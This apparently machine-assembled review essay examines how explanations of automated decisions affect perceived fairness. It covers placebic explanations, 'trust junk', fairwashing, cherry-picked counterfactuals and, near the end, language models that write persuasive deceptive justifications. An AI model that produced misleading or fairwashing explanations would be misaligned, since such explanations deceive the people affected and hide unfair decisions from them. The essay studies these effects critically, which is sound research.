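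A convincing explanation can also harm the person who receives it. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues found, in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, that a decision's outcome affects how people judge themselves more when the procedure is fair, presumably because they have less room to blame anyone else. If the loan applicant accepts the lender's reasons, he may resent the lender less but think worse of himself, which would be especially unfortunate if the model had marked him down unfairly.

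### Why a source's credibility might matter

Source credibility is the extent to which people see the source of an explanation as expert and honest. Two psychological theories suggest that it affects judgments of fairness.

In fairness heuristic theory, as Choi and Chao describe it, people who put effort into an organisation face a dilemma, because they can gain security and a sense of belonging but also risk exploitation. They quickly form an overall impression of how fair the organisation is from whatever information is easy to get and interpret, and this impression guides what they do next. The theory usually treats fairness as a basis for trust, since people who don't know whether they can trust an authority look at how fairly it treats them. But the same reasoning suggests that people will rely on trust to judge fairness when they can't judge the procedure. The loan applicant, for example,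 can't inspect the lender's model but knows the lender's name and perhaps its reputation.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, a general theory of persuasion developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, people who are willing and able to think about an argument respond mainly to its quality, while others rely more on cues such as the speaker's expertise. In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, they had students listen to a proposal for a compulsory final exam. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to argument quality. Those who would have left long before the requirement began paid more attention to whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a high-school class.

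The implications for someone who has just been refused a loan are unclear. He has a strong motive to read the letter carefully, which should make its content matter more and its source less. But he also needs to be able to assess it, and few applicants can assess a statistical model. If he can't, under both theories he would probably rely on the source instead, and a prestigious university's name, for example, might then reassure him about a biased model.

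### Who decides and who explains

The cleanest test would give everyone the same decision and reasons, and vary only whether the explainer seemed expert or honest. The experiments described here come close, but most also vary who made the decision.

Choi and Chao's participants rated AI and human decision-makers about equally for fairness after a win, but after a loss they rated the AI 0.72 points higher in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. Choi and Chao argue that winners have no reason to look further, whereas losers ask whether the decision-maker was impartial. In a later experiment, 218 students had to do five extra rounds of a tedious clicking task because an AI or a research assistant had supposedly found their performance unsatisfactory. They again rated the AI as fairer. This difference was statistically associated with their belief that the AI was unemotional, but not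 with their belief that it was objective.

If people trust AI for reasons like this, a warning about bias might correct them. In the last experiment, 1,092 people imagined being denied a bonus, and some of them first read that AI systems can learn to copy the biases of human managers. Participants rated the AI as significantly fairer than the human only when they hadn't read the warning. Choi and Chao conclude that raising awareness of bias weakens the AI's advantage. But the AI's ratings didn't differ significantly with and without the warning, so the warning may have had very little effect.

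These experiments suggest that who makes the decision matters mainly when the outcome is unfavourable. They don't show whether explanations work better from one source than another, because Choi and Chao didn't vary the explanation.

Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 250 seventh-grade pupils in China to imagine getting 6 out of 10 for their maths homework from either their regular teacher or an AI grading system. Half the pupils also read an explanation, identical for both graders, that they had lost four points for skipping steps and leaving out key derivations. On a five-point scale, the explanation raised perceived fairness from 3.17 to 3.99 for the teacher but only from 2.86 to 3.11 for the AI, and the increase for the AI was not statistically significant in their regression.

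This result is consistent with explanations working better when they come from a credible source, but it could also have arisen if the class that read the teacher's explanation happened to like its teacher, or maths, more than the other classes did. Zhang and colleagues assigned one whole class to each of the four conditions, so the effect of the source can't be separated from differences between the classes.

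The result also conflicts with the German experiment, in which specific reasons improved perceptions of automated decisions more than of human ones, and with Choi and Chao's finding that people think AI fairer after a bad outcome. Familiarity might explain this, since pupils see their teacher every day, whereas the officials and managers in the other experiments were strangers. That would fit a theory based on trust, but four classes are too few to establish it.

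In Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants read that the algorithm was built by in-house computer scientists, by in-house computer scientists and other staff, or by an outside company. This made no significant difference to ratings overall, but it greatly changed how people responded to unequal error rates. Going by the reported coefficients, they lowered perceived fairness by about a point when an outside company had built the algorithm, and by almost nothing when an in-house team had.

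Wang and colleagues suggest that people assume an in-house team has good reasons for unequal error rates, and doubt that an outside company has their interests at heart. If so, participants excused the same evidence of bias when they trusted the algorithm's builder. Even when an explanation reveals that a system is unfair, people may therefore give a trusted organisation the benefit of the doubt. However, the experiment varied who built the algorithm, not who explained it.

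The audit report in Shulner-Tal and colleagues' experiment is another borderline case. It didn't explain why the AI had recommended or rejected the candidate, but it raised perceived fairness as much as an explanation that did. Relying on an audit can be sensible, since a competent auditor knows far more about a system than someone who reads a single recommendation. But it requires trust in the auditor's honesty and skill, so part of the effect may be due to the auditor's credibility.

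In *When Trust Matters*, Brockner et al. (1997) examined when employees' trust in the people in charge is most closely tied to their support for those people, and how much this depends on outcomes. This is related to, but different from, whether an explanation is more effective when a trusted person gives it.

Trust can also raise expectations. Across five studies by Brockner, Bianchi and Van den Bos, employees with high trust in management reacted especially badly when both the outcome and the procedure were poor, while those with low trust reacted especially well when both were good. Bianchi, Brockner and Van den Bos describe the same pattern in three studies, though these may overlap with the five. If customers behave similarly, those who trust their bank most would react worst to being refused without a decent explanation. Credibility would then be no substitute for a good explanation,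 and would make one more important.

The evidence on credibility is weaker than the evidence on outcomes. Wang and colleagues assigned good and bad outcomes at random, and Brockner and Wiesenfeld drew on 45 samples, but none of the decision experiments described here varied an explainer's expertise or honesty while keeping the decision-maker the same.

### How explanations might work through outcomes, trust or blame

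The claim that explanations work through outcomes or credibility has the least support. Even where researchers have measured trust, they can't be sure whether it came before or after people judged the explanation. In the loan experiment with four levels of information, the researchers assumed in their statistical model that more information made the explanation seem more adequate, and that trust in the system followed. But the letter could instead have made the company look honest, which then made its explanation seem better. Both orders could produce much the same correlations.

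Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe an older account, Folger's referent cognitions theory, in which people resent a bad outcome when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure doesn't justify what they got. A good explanation makes the better outcome harder to imagine, so the actual one seems less bad by comparison.

Folger and colleagues tested part of this in 1983 with 60 students who lost out because of a rule change. Some believed they would have done better under the old rules, and some received a good explanation for the change. Students who believed they would have done better and got no good explanation felt the most anger and resentment. This fits the theory, but the experimenters supplied the imagined alternative themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanation changed what students imagined.

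Of the possible routes, blame has the best evidence. In *Procedural Fairness, Outcome Favorability, and Judgments of an Authority's Responsibility*, Brockner, Fishman and colleagues studied how employees react to unfavourable outcomes. In two of their three studies, the degree to which employees held the authority responsible partly explained the link between unfair procedures and bad reactions. The studies concern procedures in general rather than explanations, but they fit Shaw and colleagues' finding that excuses work better than justifications.

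Blame is different from favourability and credibility. The loan applicant might stop blaming the lender without thinking the refusal was any better for him or the lender any more expert or honest. Whether he would be right to stop depends on whether the lender was responsible. If head office really had frozen all lending, the bank manager's excuse would correct a mistake, but a false excuse could improve the applicant's fairness rating just as much.

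## Explanations that carry no relevant information

Even a false excuse gives the loan applicant a reason to consider. The lender could instead write, "We refused your loan because your application did not meet our criteria." This has the form of an explanation, but the applicant could have worked out almost all of it from the refusal. If it makes the refusal seem fairer to him, that can hardly be because he learned something about the decision.

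### What makes an explanation placebic

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no information about the reasons for a decision. Whether a statement qualifies depends partly on what the reader already knows. For example, a lender's statement that it based a decision on its criteria rules out a few possibilities, such as that it had run out of money or draws lots. An applicant who suspected one of these would learn something from the statement, but it is placebic for most applicants, who already assume that a lender has criteria.

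An explanation can also be true and informative but irrelevant. The lender could tell the applicant that its model agrees with 80.1% of the past decisions in a dataset. He would learn something about the model, but not why it turned him down.

Or the explanation could be relevant but too hard for him to understand, such as a printout of every calculation the model made in his case. He could show the printout to a statistician, who might find the reason in it, but even a statistician couldn't find a reason in "did not meet our criteria".

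People can benefit from an explanation that they only partly understand. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge an AI model's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers chose participants who were unlikely to be able to solve the problems. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the model's "reasoning trace", the working it writes out before answering.

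In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted 76% of the correct answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answer. Acceptance of wrong answers barely differed, at about 55% and 53%. Palod and colleagues conclude that the traces persuaded people without informing them, but these figures suggest that the traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which a placebic explanation couldn't do. With only 25 people in each group, chance may have played a part.

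### The photocopier study

The best-known evidence on empty reasons comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter approached 120 people about to use a copier at a university in New York and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a placebic reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if more.

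| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Placebic | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but made no difference for larger ones. Langer and colleagues suggest that people follow a script, a routine of complying when a request comes with anything that looks like a reason, and start to pay attention to the content when the favour is larger.

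Popular accounts tend to leave out the results for large favours. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) criticises a business book and a news story for claiming that the word "because" is persuasive whatever follows it. He also shows that the data are noisy. Across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised compliance from 37.5% to 50%, with a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The effect for small favours is clearer, at 33 points with a standard error of 14, but it amounts to five more people out of 15 complying. The experiment can't establish that the empty reason worked better for small favours than for large ones, because the standard error of that difference is 19 points.

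Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed results. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) found that people at copying machines complied less when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the content. Two other studies in the paper failed to reproduce the 1978 results. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the business book.

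Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, knew of only one published direct replication of the photocopier study, from 2009. In that replication, a placebic reason raised compliance by 0.67 standard deviations and a real one by 0.69, but the researchers had excluded 34 of their 163 participants. In looser replications, giving either kind of reason had effects of between 0.15 and 0.43. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of replication attempts, has no entry for the original study in its list of *Studies published in the 1970s*. This is only weak evidence that nobody has run a large modern replication, since the database also omits the one from 2009.

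Heino and colleagues also ran their own test, texting Finnish vocational students reminders to wear an activity monitor. Adding a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious", made no detectable difference to how long the students wore it, and the data ruled out an effect larger than about 0.3 standard deviations. But the students had already agreed to wear the monitor, so they may not have needed persuading.

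A loan refusal has stakes closer to those of a large favour than a small one. If Langer and colleagues are right about scripts, the man who wanted $71,000 should notice that his letter contains no reason. Someone reading about another person's loan in an online survey is less likely to notice. Experiments with invented cases may therefore overstate how well empty explanations would work on real applicants. The photocopier study also measured whether people agreed to a stranger's request, not whether they thought it was fair.

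### Empty explanations from software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on 30 people with a background in IT, who used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. One group of ten saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third read how the app used the mother's details to calculate her needs, and how certain each recommendation was.

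Nine of the ten people with placebic explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations. So did all ten people with real explanations, but only two of the ten with none. Eight people in the placebic group even agreed that the explanations made it easier to understand how the algorithm worked. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, but nobody in the group without them did.

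This is too few people to show that placebic and real explanations work equally well. If four people out of ten choose the salad, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the experiment could easily have missed a large difference. There is a hint of a difference in the answers about trust, where six people with real explanations agreed strongly, compared with three with placebic ones. The contrast with no explanation is more convincing, because nine people against two is hard to attribute to chance, even though trust was only one of several questions.

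The placebic explanations may not have been entirely empty, however. According to one of them, the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The promise of the best result carries some information even though the reason given for it doesn't, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, found no such effect on trust among 37 adolescents who used a website for practising maths. After each exercise, the site recommended others. It told some pupils only that its algorithm had calculated these recommendations. It told other pupils that the recommended exercises matched their level, and showed how many attempts their peers had needed.

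The placebo didn't significantly raise any measure of trust compared with no explanation, and pupils who saw it gave the lowest median ratings for the site's competence and integrity. Pupils given real explanations reported more trust than either of the other groups on a combined measure, but not on a single direct question. Some pupils noticed that the placebo explained nothing, but one wrote that the algorithm had recommended the exercise and "thus I trust the algorithm". Pupils in the placebo group also accepted more recommendations than those given no explanation, perhaps because people will do a suggested exercise, like a small favour, without thinking much about the reason. Each group had only 12 or 13 pupils, so neither the trust result nor the acceptance result is secure.

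Similarly, the results of a chess experiment don't support its headline claim. In the abstract of *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) state that most explanations increase satisfaction, regardless of quality. Online workers practised chess puzzles, and an AI assistant recommended the right move whenever they made a mistake. Some got no explanation, and some got a placebic one, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Others got one that taught them something they could use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once).

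The 96 people who answered the survey were about equally satisfied in all three groups, though those who saw no explanation were slightly more satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

In a later test without the assistant, people who had received useful explanations scored about 26% higher than people who had received placebic ones, though not significantly higher than people who had received none. The researchers had discarded nearly half of the test attempts, mostly because people hadn't finished the puzzle or had made too many mistakes. Yet participants didn't rate the useful explanations as better at explaining. A chess test can reveal a difference that doesn't show up in people's ratings of the explanations, but a loan applicant has no such test. If he rates an empty explanation as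 highly as a real one, he is unlikely to discover the mistake.

None of these three experiments asked about fairness, but the German experiment on public decisions did, and it had far more participants. Its letters that cited only the "applicable regulations" were close to placebic, since most people expect an authority to follow regulations. When an official had made the decision, these letters raised fairness ratings nearly half as much as letters that gave the cause, but when a machine had made it, they raised ratings only a quarter as much. This suggests that empty reasons can make decisions seem somewhat fairer, but that people also respond to content.

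### Plausible reasons with no basis

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) found a hint that some explanations make people less willing to follow an AI. They asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. Participants then saw predictions from a supposed AI, which was right only half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read "bogus explanations", which the researchers made by picking a line of the lyrics at random and having ChatGPT write a justification around it. These explanations offer a reason, so they aren't placebic, but the reason has no connection to how the AI reached its prediction.

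Seven of the 40 people with bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. This difference could easily be due to chance. When the AI disagreed with their first guess, people in both groups switched only about 8% of the time. The group with explanations also happened to guess better before seeing any predictions (70% correct against 63%), so its members may have had less reason to switch. Among the 31 people who completed a questionnaire about trust, those with explanations reported slightly more trust. The experiment is a reason to doubt that just any plausible text will sway people, but it is not much evidence that bogus explanations make people less likely to follow the AI.

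Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result with 162 people in *Explaining the Unexplainable*. Their system made random predictions about strokes, rain and whether water was safe to drink. Some participants also received explanations built from real data. For example, one explanation was that the system predicted a low risk of stroke because 86% of similar people were at low risk. The figure was accurate, but the system hadn't used it. When participants initially disagreed with the system, their odds of switching to its prediction were about twice as high if they received an explanation. Participants who received explanations also reported more trust.

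Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that explanations matter more when people can't easily judge the answer themselves. That could explain why the two experiments differed, since most people have an opinion about a song but few can tell from a list of measurements whether water is safe. This account also predicts that explanations would have a greater effect on participants who were less sure of their own answers, but the effect was not significantly greater. If the account is right, explanations with no relevant information could sway loan applicants, who can hardly ever check for themselves whether a lender's model is fair.

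### "Trust junk" and a discriminatory model

These experiments leave open whether irrelevant information can make an unfair system seem fair. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested this with a model that was unfair by design. The model predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, which Americans have to pass to practise law, and that everyone else would pass. It therefore violated demographic parity, and it also violated equality of opportunity because it predicted failure even for the Black men who would have passed.

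"Trust junk" is a term from earlier work by Wall and colleagues for visual displays that increase trust in a model without any meaningful connection to the model or its data. Correll and colleagues wanted to know whether accurate information could have the same effect. Each of their 83 participants judged whether eight candidates would pass, and saw one of three versions of the model's display:

- the baseline version, with the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about the model's origins, including the prestigious university where computer scientists had built it
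- a second version that added statistics on the model's accuracy
- a full version that also added charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's, and short profiles of three similar candidates

The accuracy figure of 93.7% sounds impressive, but most candidates in the data had passed, so a rule that passed everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time. The charts covered details such as grades, which the model ignored. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results, not the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model failed every Black man. Everything in the display was true, but some of it encouraged false beliefs about how the model worked, so the full version was misleading as well as irrelevant.

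People who saw the full version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. They were also more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Average trust scores were 16.8 with the baseline version, 20.1 with the accuracy statistics and 25.3 with the full version. Only the difference between the baseline and full versions was statistically significant.

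The evidence on fairness is weaker. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the model's fairness across races averaged 3.9 with the baseline version and 4.8 with each of the others. Answers to three other questions, about gender bias, bias in general and ethics, did not differ significantly, although the averages moved in the same direction. With four questions, there is up to a 19% chance of at least one significant result even if the display has no effect. An effect on views about race but not gender would also be odd, since the model discriminated on both.

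Participants' written comments support the result on race. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the baseline version mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's complete rule, and only three came close to working out part of it.

Participants may have trusted the model because they thought it was accurate, without thinking it was fair. Still, while the German authority might have deserved its higher ratings, no increase was warranted here, so this experiment supports the conclusion that explanations can raise trust without justification. Correll and colleagues call this effect fairwashing, which can happen without any intent to deceive.

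### Wording, completeness and overload

Researchers have proposed several reasons why uninformative explanations might work, including their wording. In the photocopier study, the placebic request differed from the bare one only by the clause "because I have to make copies", so if the effect is real, it must come from that clause. People may respond to the form of a reason, or they may find a longer request more polite. However, wording does not explain the bar exam results well, because Correll and colleagues added mostly charts and statistics.

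Another possibility is that people assume a detailed display includes everything important. Eight of the 28 people with the baseline version wrote that important information was missing, and fewer people did so in the other groups. The full version still contained nothing about how the model used race and gender, but people were less likely to notice the omission.

With overload, by contrast, people given more charts than they can take in might stop checking and accept the prediction. This would also lead to more agreement and fewer complaints, so those results are consistent with both overload and apparent completeness. Correll and colleagues leave open whether the information had "soothed" their participants or "numbed" them.

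Two other results are slight evidence against overload. People who saw the full version were more satisfied with the explanation than the others were (34.2 versus 26.4), whereas we might expect overwhelmed people to be less satisfied. People who saw only the accuracy statistics gave the same rating for racial fairness as those who saw the full version, which suggests that an impressive number might be enough to produce that rating. But the groups were small, and people are sometimes impressed by things they can't follow.

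Researchers could run a better test by showing everyone the same detailed display and telling half of them that it leaves out most of what matters about the model. If that half gave lower ratings, the other half probably assumed the display was complete. To test for overload, researchers could give people the same information in small pieces, with plenty of time to read each one. A lender should send a shorter letter if applicants feel overwhelmed, but should explain what the letter leaves out if they wrongly believe it is complete.

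## Explanations that mislead

A letter in which every word is true can still give people a false belief about the decision if they wrongly think it is complete. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give an invented example. Alice applies for a loan from Bob, whose model considers her income, her gender and how long she has worked. The model rejects her. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. This is correct, and two years later, after a raise, she gets a loan. But Bob knew, and didn't tell her, that she would also have got the loan the first time if she had been a man.

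### Three letters to Alice

Bob could have sent Alice any of three letters:

- a false one, which states that the model takes no account of gender
- a true but selective one, which mentions income and work but leaves out gender because Bob wants to hide its role
- one written in good faith, which lists only things an applicant can change, because the lender sees no point in advising anyone to become a man (in this version, Bob has no idea that the model uses gender)

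After reading any of these letters, Alice might well conclude that her gender made no difference. The table shows how three common criticisms apply to them.

| Criticism | Needs a false statement? | Needs intent? | Needs to bypass her judgment? | Letters it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | No | No | No | All three |
| Deceptive | No | Yes | No | False, selective |
| Manipulative | No | Yes | No, but the influence must be hidden | False, selective |

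An explanation is misleading if it leads people to a false belief about how a system decides, which depends partly on the reader. If Alice treats the third letter purely as advice and draws no conclusion about gender, it hasn't misled her. Showing that a letter is harmless therefore requires finding out what people believe after reading it, as well as checking that every sentence is true.

The meaning of "deceptive" is less settled. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, applies the word to true statements that mislead and to withholding information, and allows that deception can be inadvertent. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) also includes unintentional cases. But calling Bob deceptive normally means accusing him of something, so it is clearer to keep the word for explanations that someone intends to be misleading. Under this definition,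 the third letter isn't deceptive, and neither is the first if a clerk misunderstood the model and wrote the letter sincerely.

Lying is narrower, since it requires a statement that the speaker doesn't believe. Many definitions also require an intent to deceive, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes several philosophers who disagree. One of them, Thomas Carson, imagines a student who cheated but denies it to the dean. The student doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. Bob might similarly tell Alice that his model doesn't use gender, knowing that it does, just because his lawyers want the denial on file. On Carson's view, Bob would be lying even though he isn't trying to deceive Alice.

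Philosophers also disagree about whether deception has to create a false belief or can just keep someone from a true one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Alice never thinks about her gender, whether the selective letter counts as deception depends on which view is right. The answer makes little difference to her, because either way she doesn't know that she has grounds for a complaint.

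Manipulation is the hardest of the three to define. One popular idea is that it bypasses a person's reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), this definition is too narrow if bypassing reason means something like hypnosis, because it would exclude even guilt trips and emotional blackmail. The definition doesn't fit Bob's letters either. The selective letter works because Alice thinks about it and draws a reasonable conclusion from the information she has.

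In an influential alternative account, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition leaves out nagging and other open pressure, but it suits explanations better because Alice can't easily discover what Bob left out. It also covers cases with no false belief. For example, a lender could write that it refuses 34% of unmarried applicants or that it approves 66% of them. Both figures are correct, but a lender that chose the second because it sounds kinder might be manipulating its applicants.

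The third letter is hard to classify under any simple definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates manipulation into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The letter may harm Alice, and she can't see how it influences her, but nobody intended any of this. Most people would probably not call it manipulation, though it could do her as much damage as the other two letters.

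### Fairwashing and intent

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects ethical values such as fairness. They have in mind a dishonest company that exploits the law's failure to specify what a valid explanation is. Their definition doesn't mention intent, although "promoting" suggests it. Correll and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover the unintended effects of accurate but irrelevant detail.

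A misleading explanation can make a system look less fair than it is, as well as fairer, which is what fairwashing does. In the loan experiment that varied how much information people got, some participants saw gender on a list of factors and assumed the company was discriminating. If the model hardly used gender, the list was accurate but made the company look less fair than it was.

There are good reasons not to require intent. Alice loses her chance to complain whether Bob hid the truth or never knew it. Outsiders can also measure what people believe after reading a letter much more easily than they can establish why Bob wrote it. And if software writes the letter, there may be no relevant intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could then consider the designers' intentions, or ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law.

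Well-meaning designers can easily cause this sort of harm. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) introduces the term "explainability pitfalls" for the unintended bad effects of explanations, as distinct from deliberate tricks, or "dark patterns". Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that even explanations that follow the field's best practice can deceive, because people tend to overtrust systems that seem transparent.

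Intent still matters for assigning blame and deciding what to do next. An honest lender will presumably change its letters when it learns that they mislead people, but a dishonest one may look for a better way to hide the problem.

A more serious objection is that every explanation simplifies, so if misleading someone doesn't require intent, almost any explanation might count as misleading. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists, too, routinely use models with deliberate distortions. But a simplification needn't create a false belief about anything important. For example, Bob can harmlessly round Alice's income to the nearest thousand, whereas leaving out gender removes the fact she most needs to judge whether the model is fair. Sullivan wants to separate legitimate simplifications from deceptive ones, and concludes that leading explanation methods currently fall short of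 the legitimate kind but can be improved.

### Law students and a biased bail system

An explanation can match nearly all of a system's decisions and still hide that the system relies on a protected trait, because correlated features can stand in for the trait. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how people respond to such explanations, using the example of bail, where American judges decide whether defendants can go home until their trial.

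Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which details a system should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender topped the list of details to leave out, while previous time in jail and missed court dates topped the list to include. They then built a system that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

Next, 41 of the students saw either the system's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

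| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Match with the system's decisions | Would trust the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The system was the same in every row, and all three explanations matched its decisions about equally well. The students' answers depended on whether they saw race and gender, and their written reasons mostly fit this. With about ten people in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between those figures and the roughly 10% in the other groups is much less likely to be. The students had also read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but it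 evidently didn't keep them from being misled.

It is debatable whether the last two explanations were false. They summarized the system's decisions with about 98% accuracy but described its reasoning incorrectly. Someone deciding whether to deploy the system would naturally take them as descriptions of its reasoning.

Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if it leads someone to trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. Like the definition based on false beliefs, this doesn't require intent. But taken literally, it implies that the system's actual rules misled the one student in 11 who still trusted it after reading them. That student may have understood the rules and not minded them. It therefore seems better to ask what people believe about the system as well as whether they trust it. The experiment measured willingness to deploy the system, not perceived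 fairness, though the two were probably related, given the students' concern about race and gender.

The six remaining students could ask for different explanations, such as how the system treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the system. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that explanations are less likely to mislead people who can choose what to ask. Alice can't choose, because she only gets a letter.

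### When explanation methods disagree

Bob could choose between two true explanations, and a real lender may have many more. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods across four datasets and eight models. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way to decide between them.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, illustrate this with one person from an Australian credit dataset whose application failed. They used ten algorithms to look for changes that would have reversed the decision. One algorithm found none. According to another, having a bank account would have been enough, and according to a third, so would having more investments. A fourth changed all 14 of the applicant's details, including sex and age. (Because it changed everything at once, its explanation doesn't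 show that sex mattered.)

These explanations can all be true, because several different changes can each reverse a decision. Explanations that rank inputs by importance have a similar problem, because there is more than one mathematically valid way to divide credit among the inputs.

Choosing among explanations does no harm when the person choosing and the recipient want the same thing, as when data scientists look for faults in their own company's model. But a bank and a customer who suspects discrimination have different interests, and Goethals and colleagues point out that the bank can pick whichever explanation suits it and remain technically correct.

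The bank might reply that it has to pick some explanation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* considers a similar defence of "nudges", which steer people's choices through the way someone presents the options. It replies that passengers on a crowded subway can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, the bank can't avoid picking an explanation, but it can avoid picking one to hide discrimination.

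Hinns and colleagues offer a test that doesn't depend on knowing the bank's intentions. The provider needs a rule for ranking explanations, and an explanation is cherry-picked if it doesn't rank first. Bob had said that he preferred explanations with fewer changes. Changing Alice's gender is one change, while changing her income and experience is two, so by his own rule he should have told her about gender.

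However, the test catches only departures from the rule, so it would miss the good-faith letter, which follows its rule exactly and can still mislead Alice. Hinns and colleagues also found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure may be unable to detect cherry-picking, because legitimate explanations vary so much. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on auditors to catch offenders afterwards. Lenders could also give applicants several explanations, which would make it harder to hide an important one.

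### Whether fairwashing is a structural risk

Popoola and Sheppard go further and call fairwashing a "structural risk" of all post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after a model has made its decision. They sketch a proof that for any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair one that the method can't distinguish. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, however good the methods become.

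This is a strong argument against treating an explanation as proof that a model is fair, but it doesn't support all of their claims. It depends on a model that someone has designed to look fair under inspection, so it doesn't show that an ordinary lender's explanations will hide unfairness. It also doesn't cover post-hoc methods that use the model's internals. And it concerns only what a method can distinguish, whereas fairwashing also requires people to form a false impression.

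Popoola and Sheppard give other reasons to worry about ordinary models. If gender is correlated with income, for example, a common type of explanation may attribute some of gender's influence to income, making gender look less important. This can happen even when the designer is honest, so it is fair to call part of the problem "structural".

This risk exists everywhere, but it is larger in some cases than in others. Lakkaraju and Bastani's six students used a post-hoc method too, and five of them did not trust the biased system when they could ask about race and gender. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested a way of scoring explanations on models altered to hide discrimination, and the method always scored the correct explanation above the fairwashed ones. Popoola and Sheppard themselves accept that auditing with explanations can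 be useful in practice, and that models simple enough for people to read directly largely avoid the problem. Post-hoc explanations can reveal unfairness but can't rule it out. These findings are of little help to Alice, because she has neither an auditor nor access to the model.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a plausible justification for almost anything, including a wrong answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive these justifications are in an experiment with 589 participants and 11,780 observations. Participants judged whether news headlines were true, not whether decisions were fair.

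Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false". Others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's. Danry and colleagues call an explanation "deceptive" if it argues that a true headline is false or that a false one is true. This definition is based on the explanation's content, so it covers a language model's mistakes as well as deliberate misinformation.

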